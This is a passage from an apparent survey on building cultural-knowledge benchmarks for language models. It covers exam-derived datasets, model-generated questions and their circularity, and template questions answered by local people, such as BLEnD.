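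Exam papers already contain the question, the options and the answer. For IndoMMLU, described in *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (Koto, Aisyah and colleagues, 2023), seven teachers gathered 14,981 school and university-entrance questions from public websites. In their survey, Pawar and colleagues count 46% of these questions as culture-specific. This combines the roughly 21% that test the Indonesian language and the 25% that concern nine local languages and cultures. One of the local questions asks how an *anak pisang* is related to an *induak bako*, which are Minangkabau kinship terms for children and their aunt on the father's side. GPT-3.5, then a leading model, got 62% of the Indonesian language questions right and 39% of the local ones, where guessing would have given about 27%.

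*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) similarly collects 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. Its sources include school exams, driving tests and professional licensing exams, and about 40% of the questions come from earlier datasets. It labels only 16.4% of the questions, roughly 32,000, as cultural. The label applies to a whole exam, so every question in a Greek history paper counts as cultural, whatever its content. Most of the rest depend on the region in some other way, for example through local law, and about a third don't depend on it at all.

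The history exams are the best evidence that such exams test local knowledge. For each language, Romanou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's results on the region's own history with its results on general history taught in the same region. GPT-4o did better on general history in every language except Telugu. General weakness in a language can't explain this gap, because both exams are in the same language, but the regional exams might simply be harder.

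### What the checks cover

All of these builders had people check the material, but they checked different things.

| Dataset | What people checked | How much they checked |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | Whether statements marked true were correct and those marked false were incorrect | Ten random samples per processing step, with five judges; 92–93% passed after the last step |
| CultureBank | Format, meaningfulness, and whether related information exists online | 200 random statements, with four annotators; 93–94% traceable, about 85% meaningful |
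| CaLMQA (2024) | Whether each question was suitable | Every question, by at least one of the researchers |
| IndoMMLU | Whether the question, options and answer matched the source page | Random questions from each of the seven teachers; all found to be accurate work |
| INCLUDE | Whether the program had copied the question and options correctly | The 118,606 newly collected questions, by native speakers |

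Only the CultureAtlas check tests directly whether a statement is true, and it is very small. Its judges identified with places such as the United States, China, Korea and India, so the 93% pass rate is weak evidence about the statements on Bhutan or Botswana. The check does show that processing helped, since only 49.5% of sentences passed before a model rewrote them to stand on their own. This was partly because a sentence like "they are given by the married to the unmarried" makes no sense outside its paragraph.

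Shi and colleagues say they checked whether statements were traceable because self-reported experiences are hard to fact-check. That is a fair reason, but popular stereotypes are also easy to trace, so finding that 93% of statements are traceable does not mean that 93% are true.

For exam questions, the builders check only that the text was copied correctly and rely on the examiners for the answers. This seems reasonable, since teachers write the questions, and pupils whose marks depend on them have good reason to complain about a wrong answer key. However, the gold answer is then the one the school system accepts, which for history or religion may differ from what many people in the country believe.

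### From a statement to a test item

A true statement isn't yet a test. The builder has to put it in a form that a model can get wrong.

The simplest way to turn extracted statements into a test item is to hide the name of the group. Nguyen and colleagues showed GPT-3 CANDLE's five top-ranked statements on a topic, with the country's name removed, and asked it to guess the country. Across 100 countries, it was right 85% of the time from statements about food, 62% from clothing and 75% on average across five topics. The researchers wanted to show that the statements were informative, but the task can also be used in a benchmark. No annotator has to supply the correct answer, provided the five statements don't fit a neighbouring country equally well. However, for most purposes a model needs to give the customs of a known country, as when someone is planning a dinner in Hanoi.

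To create false statements for CultureAtlas's true-or-false items, Fung and colleagues gave a language model a true statement and asked it for untrue norms on the same topic. They discarded any that GPT-4 judged absurd or very hard to believe, because these would be too easy to recognize as false. They then searched the web and discarded any that the search results supported. In the human check, 81.1% of the unfiltered statements passed, compared with 90.1% after the GPT-4 filter and 92.0% after the web search.

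The web search is the least reliable step. It found no support for the statement that people in Bhutan wear "Khyenkhor Robes", woven with threads that monks have blessed, at special ceremonies. That statement is probably made up, but a search would also find no support for a real Bhutanese custom that nobody has described online. This hardly matters for France, but for the places where a cultural benchmark is most needed, failing to find a statement is poor evidence that it is false.

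Customs also tend to vary, so it is hard to invent one that nobody follows. CultureAtlas marks as false a statement that people in India commonly mix rice with chutney. But mixing rice with *pachadi*, a kind of chutney, is ordinary in Andhra Pradesh, so a model that knows about *pachadi* may lose a point for accepting the statement. False statements work better when they reverse a definite belief or custom. For example, another CultureAtlas item claims that gifts of money with a four in the amount bring good luck in Macau, but four is notoriously unlucky there.

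ChatGPT did very well on this test. Its F-score, which combines the share of accepted statements that were true with the share of true statements that were accepted, was 93.1, and 92.1 for countries with few resources online. This gives some support to Ziems and colleagues' claim that models already know what builders extract from the web (the Wikipedia pages may well have been in the training data). But the true statements come from Wikipedia and the false ones from a language model, so ChatGPT may instead have told them apart by their style. One false statement, about Chinese pupils giving their teachers thank-you notes in red envelopes, ends by explaining that this symbolizes respect and appreciation. A model could learn to reject such sentences without any knowledge of China. A builder could test for this by having a model rewrite the true statements in the same style as the false ones.

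Multiple-choice items need distractors that are wrong but plausible. BLEnD takes its distractors from other countries' answers, and a benchmark built from CANDLE's clusters could do the same, pairing a Vietnamese breakfast dish with breakfast dishes from three other countries. The similarity measure σ would help catch a distractor that is also true of Vietnam, but only if it appears in Vietnam's own clusters. A dish that is common in Vietnam but that English-speaking writers never mentioned would be kept as a distractor, even though it is a correct answer.

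Exam questions come with distractors written by people who know what local pupils confuse, but the number of options varies. IndoMMLU kept three to five per question, so the score from guessing differs by subject. For the smaller versions of INCLUDE used to test models, Romanou and colleagues left out questions with fewer than four options and cut the longer ones down to four. Guessing then scores 25% on average throughout, but questions that had five options became slightly easier, especially if the one removed was the most tempting.

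CultureBank's items are closest to what a user might ask. For each statement, a model writes a scenario, a person who needs advice and a question. GPT-4 then judges whether the reply to that question contains the original statement. A good reply may not contain it, however. In Shi and colleagues' example, the statement is that people in Japan don't tip, and the generated question is what gesture expresses thanks there. "Bow" would be a good reply, but it doesn't mention tipping. Annotators judged that 86% of the questions were grounded in their statements, but even a grounded question may not require the statement in its answer. GPT-4 itself averaged 66.1 on this test, and it may have lost some points for good answers that left out the statement.

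### What the texts leave out

The most obvious gap is in low-resource languages, which Arora and colleagues define in CaLMQA as those that Google Translate doesn't support or that have no Wikipedia of their own. Afar has no Wikipedia, so adding local-language editions, as Fung and colleagues did, can't fill the gap for Afar. CANDLE and CultureBank used only English text, so they could draw on Afar speakers only if those speakers wrote in English.

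Even in well-documented languages, people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. Few Indonesians have a reason to explain on a website that guests take their shoes off at the door. They are more likely to mention a host who told them to keep their shoes on. Because of this reporting bias, how often a practice is mentioned in text is an unreliable guide to how common it is, which is one reason Nguyen and colleagues didn't rank by frequency alone.

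The usual methods of removing noise widen the gap. CANDLE summarized only clusters with at least three sentences and dropped those that came from too few websites. CultureBank required five comments. Such thresholds are sensible, because a claim that appears once on the web is often a mistake or a joke. But a real custom of a small group may also appear only once, and a count can't tell the two apart, though someone who knows the group could.

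Extracted statements may also reflect an outsider's view of a culture. People post under #cultureshock about cultures that aren't their own, so CultureBank records that Americans in France are surprised by electricity bills and driving habits. This is useful to Americans moving to France, but it isn't how the French would describe themselves. Shi and colleagues recommend that future datasets record whose perspective a statement reflects. For a country that appears in English mostly through travel writing and news reports, an extraction system may find mostly outsiders' statements, and agreement among them doesn't make them more representative of the local view.

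Exams avoid this because insiders write them, but they cover only the syllabus. In Indonesia, provincial policy determines which local culture pupils study. IndoMMLU covers nine local cultures in a country with between 600 and 1,200 ethnic groups, depending on how one counts.

Local scholarship is a promising source that benchmark builders have mostly overlooked. For *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding*, Kartiyasa, Cao and Li (2026) collected 21,374 articles from 151 Indonesian journals and used a language model to extract about 102,000 entries of cultural facts, leaving out authors' personal opinions and long passages on statistics. Like CANDLE's output, these entries are reference material for models, not a benchmark. On IndoCulture, an existing benchmark of 2,429 questions about eleven provinces, the best model's accuracy rose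 from 75.4% to 79.3% when it could consult the entries. With Indonesian Wikipedia added, the top score was 81.4%. The journals evidently contain facts that the models had not learned or could not reproduce. Some of the roughly 19% of questions still answered incorrectly may concern customs that neither source describes, but the scores don't distinguish these from failed searches or disputed gold answers.

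## Generating cultural questions with language models

Searching the web for customs is wasteful, since a system like CANDLE discards nearly all the text it processes. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so a benchmark builder can have a model write the material instead.

Benchmark builders use language models to generate cultural questions in three ways. They prompt a model to describe customs without giving it source documents, have it write questions from documents, or have it adapt an English test for another country.

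### Asking a model what it remembers

*Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024) describes MANGO, a collection of 167,000 statements about customs obtained from GPT-3.5. A benchmark builder could turn these statements into test items in the same way as CANDLE's, though neither collection is itself a test.

Each statement consists of a concept, a culture and a claim, such as "tipping", "Japan" and "not a common practice". Asking about every pair of concept and culture would take too many prompts, and many pairs would make no sense. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave GPT-3.5 only a concept or only a culture and let it supply the other. For example, a prompt about chopsticks produced one claim about Japan and a contrasting one about Western countries. Cultures that appeared in the answers became new prompts, so the list grew from 286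 cultures to more than 10,000. The researchers ran each prompt five times, grouped similar statements into clusters, and treated frequent repetition as a sign of importance. The model fees came to $112.

Crowdworkers rated whether statements sampled from MANGO and CANDLE represented real cultural knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 2. MANGO averaged 1.53 and CANDLE 1.42. This is modest evidence that GPT-3.5 was at least as good a source as the web crawl, because agreement among the raters was low, a fifth of them said they weren't familiar with the cultures, and smoothly written claims may look more plausible.

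MANGO also covers its reported 11,000 cultures unevenly. It has 9,097 statements about the United States and 73 about Maori culture. Another 5,788 concern "Western countries", a category probably too broad for anyone to write a gold answer for. The prompts may have encouraged such groupings, since their examples contrasted whole regions (rice is a staple in East Asia and a side dish in Europe). Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-3.5's training data left out, and that no one can trace a statement back to its source. With CANDLE, readers can look up the original sentence.

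Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, asked GPT-4o for sequences of actions instead of single facts. Their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph links actions with relations such as "what the person would want to do next". In one Indonesian example, someone looking for breakfast finds *soto ayam*, a chicken soup, and then feels its warmth and comfort. GPT-4o extended the sequences over three rounds, adding steps between two actions and after the last one. The graph covers China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, in English and in each country's own language.

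Two native speakers per country judged samples of the output. They marked 57% of the English statements about Egypt as specific to Egyptian culture, but only 13% of the Arabic ones. Most of the Arabic statements were correct but too generic to use as cultural items. English statements were also more often culturally specific for China (81% against 59%) and Japan (73% against 56%), while the rates for Indonesia were nearly equal (40% against 42%). Tonga and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training data in the local languages. However, the Japanese chains of actions were coherent 64% of the time, compared with 43% for the English chains about Japan.

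The most specific material comes out in English, which is awkward for anyone building a test in Arabic because translating it introduces new errors. Tonga and colleagues advise against treating their graph as a formal dataset.

### Writing questions from documents

A model that writes questions from a document doesn't need to have learned the facts beforehand. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to produce 19,360 question-answer pairs in seven languages.

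They first merged five library classification systems into a list of 12 broad topics and 130 narrower ones. GPT-4 then added an average of over 1,000 keywords per language. For each keyword, the system retrieves pages in English and the target language from sources such as Wikipedia. A model discards pages without relevant cultural content, extracts facts from the rest, and writes a question and a detailed answer for each fact.

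Two native speakers per language checked 120 of the pairs. On average, they found 96% of the questions clear and 84% culturally relevant, and they rated 99% of the answers good. Relevance ranged from 67% in Korean to 95% in Spanish. The topic list probably explains some of the irrelevant questions, since library classifications include medicine and applied science. The speakers judged answers against the reference text, so the 99% mainly shows that the answers agree with Wikipedia.

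Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) used more specialized sources in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark covers the Hakka of Taiwan, a minority with its own language. They digitized reference books and archives into an encyclopedia of 2,029 entries and added material from the education ministry's Hakka knowledge base. They then used prompt templates to generate 36,522 draft questions from these entries. Experts in Hakka language and culture revised ambiguous or inaccurate drafts over several rounds, and the final benchmark has 10,158 questions.

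The questions follow Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme with six levels, from recalling facts to creating something new. All of them are multiple choice, a format that suits recall but is an odd way to test creation. A task such as designing an exhibition of Hakka heritage becomes a choice between designs, and the experts decide in advance which is best.

### Adapting English tests

Adapting an existing English test looks like the least work, because it already has questions, options and answers. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024) tried this with CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

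They looked for items with a concept, name or place that didn't fit Indonesia. To judge concepts, they asked GPT-3.5 five yes-or-no questions ("Can one find snow in Indonesia?") and took the majority answer. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote about 2,000 of the unsuitable items, replacing koalas with orangutans, for example, and snow with volcanic ashfall. Some changes were less successful. The model translated "orchestra pit" as the Indonesian for "orchestra well" and used the Komodo dragon as a replacement suspiciously often.

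A trial run of direct adaptation into Sundanese, a language with about 34 million speakers, mostly in West Java, produced errors in 90% of the samples. One error turned the bald eagle into a non-existent creature whose name means roughly "eagle flower". Putri and colleagues therefore used Google's translation service to translate the Indonesian versions into Sundanese.

Machine translation without adaptation can be worse still. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three specialists in Icelandic linguistics label samples from twelve Icelandic benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the items sampled from a machine-translated MMLU were valid, though the sample had only 28 items. Of 250 items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, none were valid. By contrast, the sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and localized,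 contained no severely flawed items.

The label "human-translated" isn't always reliable either. Belebele, a reading test, reports using no machine translation, but one Icelandic item uses *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird, where the correct answer is the country Turkey.

### The same concepts for people and for GPT-4 Turbo

Putri and colleagues also compared human and model writers. They drew up 750 concepts in five categories: food, places, culture, history and activities. Twelve annotators from Java and Bali, six for each language, wrote about 1,500 questions in Indonesian and 1,500 in Sundanese. GPT-4 Turbo received the same concepts and wrote questions directly in both languages, with five options and an answer for each question.

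The researchers then reviewed 300 of the generated items in each language and all 158 test items in the adapted set. They counted any error, even a typo.

| Share without errors | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, generated directly | 68.67% | 51.00% |
| Questions, adapted from English | 75.32% | 15.19% |
| Answer options, generated directly | 93.00% | 58.67% |
| Answer options, adapted from English | 62.66% | 38.61% |

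In Indonesian, the adapted questions had slightly fewer errors than the generated ones, but the generated options were much better. Many of these errors are minor. Typos and similar slips account for more than half of the faulty generated questions in Indonesian, and incorrect capitalization accounts for many of the faulty adapted options.

The Sundanese errors are more serious. In 32% of the generated items, GPT-4 Turbo wrote options in the wrong language, and another 8% had invalid options, often because none of the five was correct. The 15.19% for adapted Sundanese questions largely reflects the poor quality of machine translation in 2023, since translation errors affected 41% of them. Generating questions directly was clearly the better method for a language like Sundanese, but about half of those questions still needed repair.

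Error counts don't measure whether a question is worth asking. Given the concept *kerupuk* (crackers), a human annotator could ask about *kerupuk rambak*, a particular kind of cracker. GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about the common main ingredient of crackers. This question is correct and relevant to Indonesia, but someone who has never been there might well be able to answer it.

The generated questions also have a smaller vocabulary, with 6,677 different words compared with 8,596 in the human-written questions. Putri and colleagues report that 65.48% of the model's vocabulary appears in the human set, while only 39.75% of the human vocabulary appears in the model's. However, the human set has more questions, so it would be expected to contain more different words. The two percentages are also inconsistent with the totals, since the first implies about 4,400 shared words and the second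 about 3,400. Examples of words that occurred only in the human questions, such as *cimol*, a street snack made from tapioca flour, are therefore better evidence than the percentages.

Language models also scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. MistralOrca, which was trained mainly in English, had one of the largest gains, which suggests that many generated questions need little local knowledge. Errors in the generated questions don't seem to explain the difference, because scores barely changed after the researchers corrected them.

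The comparison wasn't entirely even. GPT-4 Turbo was prompted for an Indonesian or Sundanese "commonsense" question about each concept, while the annotators were told to prioritize daily life or local culture and to draw on their own backgrounds. Reviewers also sent faulty questions back to the annotators, and a meeting covered common mistakes, but the model got no such feedback. Before those checks, one annotator had asked which type of restaurant is the most famous in the world. Some of the blandness of GPT-4 Turbo's questions may therefore come from its instructions, and a prompt with the full guidelines might have produced better ones.

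### Stories in Javanese and Sundanese

In *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025) gave models more help and got more favourable results. They had six models write short stories on topics such as weddings, food and farming. Each story has four sentences, followed by a right and a wrong ending. Every prompt included five example stories that the researchers had translated from Indonesian and adapted to Javanese or Sundanese customs.

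Two native speakers rated 50 stories from each source. The table gives the share that both accepted for the two strongest models, for native writers, and for Indonesian stories that people had corrected and localized after machine translation.

| Source | Culturally relevant (Sundanese / Javanese) | Correct (Sundanese / Javanese) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% / 68% | 80% / 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% / 74% | 86% / 92% |
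| Native writers | 96% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Translated and edited | 14% / 18% | 100% / 100% |

The two models' stories were about as culturally relevant as those written by people, as the gap between 74% and 66% is only four stories. The models made more mistakes, but the comparison favours the human writers here because their stories had already passed a check by a second native speaker. Results also depended heavily on the model, and Mixtral, an open model, produced no correct stories in either sample.

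Adapting a story by editing its details doesn't change what it is about. The translated stories came from a neighbouring culture, their language was faultless, and editors had replaced names, buildings and food, but fewer than one in five seemed culturally relevant.

These results are compatible with the cracker example because Pranida and colleagues asked whether a story was relevant to the culture, not whether it contained anything an outsider wouldn't know. A story about *gudeg*, the jackfruit stew that is Yogyakarta's best-known dish, counts as much as one about a custom from a single village. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were also newer than GPT-4 Turbo and had local examples to imitate, so the better result could come from the models, the prompts or the easier standard.

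### Circularity

A language model that generates questions from its training data alone can't cover customs missing from that data, and people using the benchmark won't notice the omission.

Suppose a culture has 1,000 customs worth asking about. Models A and B can each answer questions about 600 of them, but only 400 are the same. If A is used to generate a test covering its own 600 customs, it can score 100%, while B scores 67% (400 out of 600). A fair test of all 1,000 customs would give both models 60%, so A's test overstates both scores and makes two equally good models look very different.

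Real models score below 100% on material they generated themselves, because they can state a fact in response to one prompt and fail to apply it in response to another. MANGO contains GPT-3.5's statement that tipping is uncommon in Japan. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the next line for a Japanese host in a Tokyo restaurant, the host thanked an American guest for his generous tip.

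Researchers have measured the advantage outside cultural testing. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. The bias is the difference between two such ratios:

bias = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a test made by people)

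A model that is exactly average on the human test has a relative score of 1 there, so a bias of 0.1 would make it look 10% better than average on its own test. The mean bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Yuan and colleagues then separated three causes of the bias. In mathematics, wrong gold answers produced a bias of 0.092, the choice of questions 0.025, and the model's own phrasing, the most intuitive explanation, 0.021. (They measured each cause separately, so these figures don't add up to the total bias.) The main problem is that a model repeats its own mistakes. If it wrongly writes that people in some country tip, this becomes the gold answer, and the model later earns a point for repeating it.

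The choice of questions may matter more in a cultural test than it did here, because culture includes things like village customs that were never described on the web, and mathematics has no equivalent.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, then translated them into English and scored all three models' translations. Every model ranked itself first when its scores were averaged over the languages.

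Writing the texts was enough to produce some bias. Even when an independent program did the scoring, Claude ranked 0.09 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts, and GPT-4.1 ranked 0.24 places higher. When the models also did the scoring, Claude's advantage grew to 0.55 places, which is large in a ranking of three. Xu and colleagues attribute part of this bias to repetitive writing. In languages where a model has little to draw on, it uses a narrow set of patterns that it handles better than its competitors. Benchmark builders often have the most reason to want to avoid paying annotators in these same languages.

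Putri and colleagues' results differ: nearly all the models scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on human-written ones, but the gap was narrower for the GPT models than for many others. If the generated questions had mainly favoured GPT-4 Turbo itself, one would expect a wider gap for the GPT models, although they already scored so well that they had less room to gain. The greater problem in that study seems to be that the generated questions were too easy for all the models. Putri and colleagues defend the generated set as a way to measure how far smaller local models lag behind GPT-4, which is a reasonable use, but the set can't show what GPT-4 itself lacks.

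### What retrieval and review can fix

Benchmark builders can reply that circularity is a problem only when a model writes questions from memory. A source document can supply facts that the model never learned, and human reviewers can correct the model's mistakes.

The Hakka benchmark supports the point about documents. Lee and colleagues tested three models with and without access to the Hakka knowledge base. The models answered 80–82% of questions correctly without it and 90–93% with it. On questions that only required recalling a fact, scores rose from 69–77% to 92–97%. The sources evidently contain facts that the models couldn't produce on their own. Still, 80% is a high score for a supposedly under-documented minority culture, when guessing would give 25%. Unaided models did worst on plain recall, so some of the more elaborate questions probably test general good sense more than knowledge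 of the Hakka.

Retrieval also helps only with topics that someone thinks to look up. CultureSynth searched for keywords generated by GPT-4, so a custom missing from those keywords could get in only if it appeared on a page about something else. The Hakka questions avoid this problem because people chose the encyclopedia's entries. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) instead takes its topics from the learning objectives in national school curricula.

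As for review, these are the results where researchers checked or filtered what models had written:

| Material | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hakka drafts (Lee and colleagues) | 36,522 | 10,158 kept after expert review and revision (28%) |
| Javanese and Sundanese stories (Pranida and colleagues) | 12,000 | 1,220 kept by an automatic filter (10%) |
| CultureSynth pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | Sample of 840 | 84% culturally relevant |
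| Unchecked Icelandic questions from Wikipedia (Ingimundarson and colleagues) | Sample of 250 | Fewer than half valid |

These shares aren't error rates. The story filter was a small classifier trained on 600 human ratings, and it agreed with people only 68% of the time, so it must have thrown out many good stories. The Hakka team also removed drafts in several rounds, and some of those may have been just redundant. But even in the best case, about one item in six was unsuitable for a cultural test, which is too many to publish without checking.

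In the Icelandic audit, questions that GPT-4o wrote from Icelandic Wikipedia and people then corrected were much better than unchecked questions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the corrected set still had errors. One of the unchecked questions asks for the parents of a "Sigurjón Nordal", who does not appear in the source article. Because different models wrote the two sets, human correction may not explain all of the difference.

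How reviewers handle bad questions affects circularity. A model is most likely to write false questions about customs on which it is weak. If reviewers delete such a question, the test loses an item on one of these customs and favors the model more. If they correct it, the custom stays in the test with a gold answer that the model would have got wrong. Correcting questions therefore removes the largest bias that Yuan and colleagues found, while deleting them can add to the bias from the choice of questions. Neither adds customs that were missing from the model's output.

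Replacing the human reviewers with a model saves money but weakens the check. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) used a language model to filter generated Indonesian questions that take several steps to answer. Compared with native speakers, the model may have misjudged about 22% of the questions it accepted. It also agreed with them less on bad questions, which the filter is meant to catch, than on good ones.

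### Newer generators

GPT-4 Turbo was a leading model when Putri and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2023, but it is far behind the models of 2026. No one seems to have directly repeated their comparison with a current model, so their error rates aren't a reliable guide to what a benchmark builder would get today.

Some of the faults have probably shrunk a lot. Indonesian words in Sundanese options are a fluency problem, and native speakers already rated Sundanese stories by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus above 4 out of 5 for fluency. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* used GPT-5.2 to grade its generated pairs, which averaged 8.6 out of 10 for cultural appropriateness and 7.8 for language. A model gave these scores, but the researchers also inspected every Korean item by hand and found that most questions captured their topic.

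It is less clear that a stronger model would have generated a question about *kerupuk rambak*. The information is very likely in the model, since people have written about this cracker online, and a prompt asking for regional detail might be enough to elicit it. A better prompt won't help with customs that nobody has written down.

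## Asking local people fixed or template questions

People who follow a custom can describe it even if nobody has ever written it down. A benchmark builder can collect such knowledge from many countries by asking people in each one the same questions. These are usually templates with a slot for the country's name.

### An early version with five countries

*GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested language models from before ChatGPT by having them fill a gap in a templated sentence. People from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya first listed concepts that exist in all five countries but differ between them, such as the colour of a wedding dress, which is white at American weddings and usually red at traditional Chinese and Indian ones. The researchers excluded festival names because these are rare words in some languages, and a model might get the word wrong even if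 it had learned the custom.

The annotators turned 16 concepts into English sentences with a slot for the country and a gap for the answer, and supplied the answers for countries they knew. These answers were checked in a survey with 33 responses from the five countries, and only those with majority support were kept. For each sentence, the model chose from a list of the correct answers for all five countries and some extra options. For China, the list included the wrong answer "white" because it is the correct answer for the United States.

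Since only the country's name changes, researchers can isolate its effect. Yin and colleagues scored each option by its average log-probability in the full sentence, minus its average log-probability in the same sentence without the country:

score(red) = log P(red, given "Chinese weddings") − log P(red, given "weddings")

An option therefore gains nothing from being a common word.

The benchmark has 3,125 prompts but only about 25 underlying questions, because each question appears in five languages, five wordings and five country versions. Paying the annotators cost only around $150, though the researchers did some of the work themselves.

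### Where BLEnD's questions came from

BLEnD applied the method to everyday life in 16 places. Myung and colleagues asked at least two people from each place to write questions in six categories: food, sports, family, education, work life, and holidays and leisure. They told the writers to avoid yes-or-no questions, stereotyped topics and, as far as possible, questions about plain facts. With 10 to 15 questions per category, the writers must have produced at least 960 drafts. The researchers then removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one place, which left 500.

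Local people wrote the questions, but most of the questions each annotator answered came from other places. If every place contributed equally, an Ethiopian annotator would have answered about 31 questions from Ethiopia and 469 from elsewhere.

Five people per place then answered the translated questions, without help from search engines or chatbots. The builders discarded each "I don't know" and collected another response, until they had five valid ones or more than five people had said they didn't know. This evens out the vote counts, but the votes on an obscure sport then come from the few people who follow it. The instructions warned crowdworkers that overusing "I don't know" could get their work rejected, which may have encouraged some guessing.

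For the multiple-choice version, Myung and colleagues dropped a question for all countries if an annotator in any country replied that it didn't apply to the local culture. They also dropped questions that more than three annotators couldn't answer, and those on which no two annotators agreed.

### From votes to a gold answer

One of the 500 questions asks on which holiday all family members tend to reunite. The votes for the United States and the United Kingdom, and what BLEnD's rules make of them, are as follows:

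| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Thanksgiving 4, Christmas 2 | Christmas 5 |
| Accepted as a short answer | Thanksgiving or Christmas | Christmas |
| Gold answer in multiple choice | Thanksgiving | Christmas |
| Some possible distractors | Spring Festival, Eid al-Fitr, Chuseok | Thanksgiving, Spring Festival, Eid al-Fitr, Chuseok |

The American votes, counted after reviewers had merged variant wordings, add up to six because at least one person named both holidays.

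The builders took distractors (wrong options) from answers that had at least two votes in some other country. They then used GPT-4 to remove any that had the same meaning as an answer from the target country, or were broader or narrower terms for one (as "fruit" is for "apple"). Christmas had five votes in the United Kingdom, but it couldn't be a distractor for the United States because two Americans also named it. Each item had at most one distractor from any country. If there were too few candidates, GPT-4 generated the rest.

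The American minority answer therefore counts as correct in the short-answer version and never appears in the multiple-choice version, which seems fair. An answer that none of the five people gave can count as wrong in both versions. Many British Muslim families gather at Eid, for example, but "Eid" is wrong as a short answer for the United Kingdom, and it can be a distractor in the multiple-choice version, since four Indonesians voted for Eid al-Fitr. The multiple-choice item is still defensible, because Christmas is clearly the best option for the country as a whole.

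When answers tie, BLEnD makes a separate version of the question for each one. All five South Koreans named both Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival, and Lunar New Year, so each is the gold answer in its own version. BLEnD also uses every possible combination of three distractors, so a question with six candidate distractors yields 20 items. This is how 500 templates became 37,557 multiple-choice items, and some topics grew far more than others. Holidays make up 92 of the 500 templates but 2,135 of Iran's 3,699 items, so a plain average over Iran's items would mostly measure knowledge of Iranian holidays.

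### The extension to 33 language-culture pairs

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) added 17 language-culture pairs for a competition, bringing the total to 33. The new pairs include Basque in the Basque Country, Tamil in Sri Lanka, and Malay, Mandarin and Tamil in Singapore. Treating Singapore's communities separately improves on having one set of answers per country.

The team translated BLEnD's existing questions or, where a suitable version existed, adapted it. For Australia, this meant little more than replacing "the U.S." in the English text. At least five local people then answered for each pair. Nobody from Bulgaria or Japan contributed a question, so the new annotators could only answer questions from people in the first 16 places. They could mark a question as not applying to their culture, such as one about the Mid-Autumn Festival for Bulgarians.

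Quality control was stricter in some respects. Annotators had to pass a test of 30 questions and faced attention checks during the work. Local people also reviewed the multiple-choice items and flagged any with a second correct option. GPT-4's check in the original BLEnD compared distractors only with the answers that annotators had already given. A local reviewer can also catch a distractor that is true of the country but that none of the five people happened to mention. (Even so, multiple choice remained much the easier format: GPT-4.1 averaged 93% on it and 60% on short answers.)

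### What identical questions allow

If a model scores 70% on an Indonesian benchmark and 60% on a Korean one, the Korean questions may just be harder. Myung and colleagues wanted to rule this out, and they knew of no earlier work that had asked models the same questions across such a range of languages and cultures.

North and South Korea show the value of this. Tested in Korean, GPT-4 got 81% of the South Korean questions right and 49% of the North Korean ones. Neither general weakness in Korean nor the choice of topics can explain a gap that large. The North Korean questions also had more accepted answers on average (3.64 against 2.83), which should have made them easier. But the North Korean answers came from five people aged over 40, three of whom had spent less than half their lives there, so GPT-4 may have lost some points for answers that were true of North Korea more recently.

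Shared questions also let researchers compare answers from different places. Answers overlapped most between Indonesia and West Java, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. One would expect these pairs to overlap, which is some reassurance that the answers reflect real similarities between cultures.

The questions are less identical than they look, however. Myung and colleagues print six of them in every language, and at least three of those translations changed the meaning:

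- The question about street food became, in Arabic, a question about popular traditional dishes. Algerians answered with couscous.
- The question about weekend family activities with a child became, in Hausa, a question about which housework children like to do. Three people in Northern Nigeria said sweeping.
- The question about the most important perk for employees became, for North Korea, a choice between three named benefits.

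The Hausa case also affects the English version, because BLEnD scores English replies against translations of the same answers. If a model is asked in English about family activities in Northern Nigeria and suggests visiting relatives, BLEnD would mark it wrong for not mentioning chores.

The length of the answer lists also varies. A question about the United States has 4.38 accepted answers on average, and one about Ethiopia has 2.55, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. This probably explains only a small part of the gap in scores, because Assam has the longest lists, at 4.65, and GPT-4 still got only 49% in Assamese.

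### What the shared list leaves out

Researchers who use a template assume that the thing it covers exists in every country. One BLEnD question concerns the most popular indoor sport. All the American respondents said basketball, but three Ethiopians didn't know and one said boxing. In Northern Nigeria, the answers were football and riddles, with one vote each. People in Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria probably don't use "indoor sport" much as a category, in which case a model's score on the question is a poor measure of its knowledge of either place.

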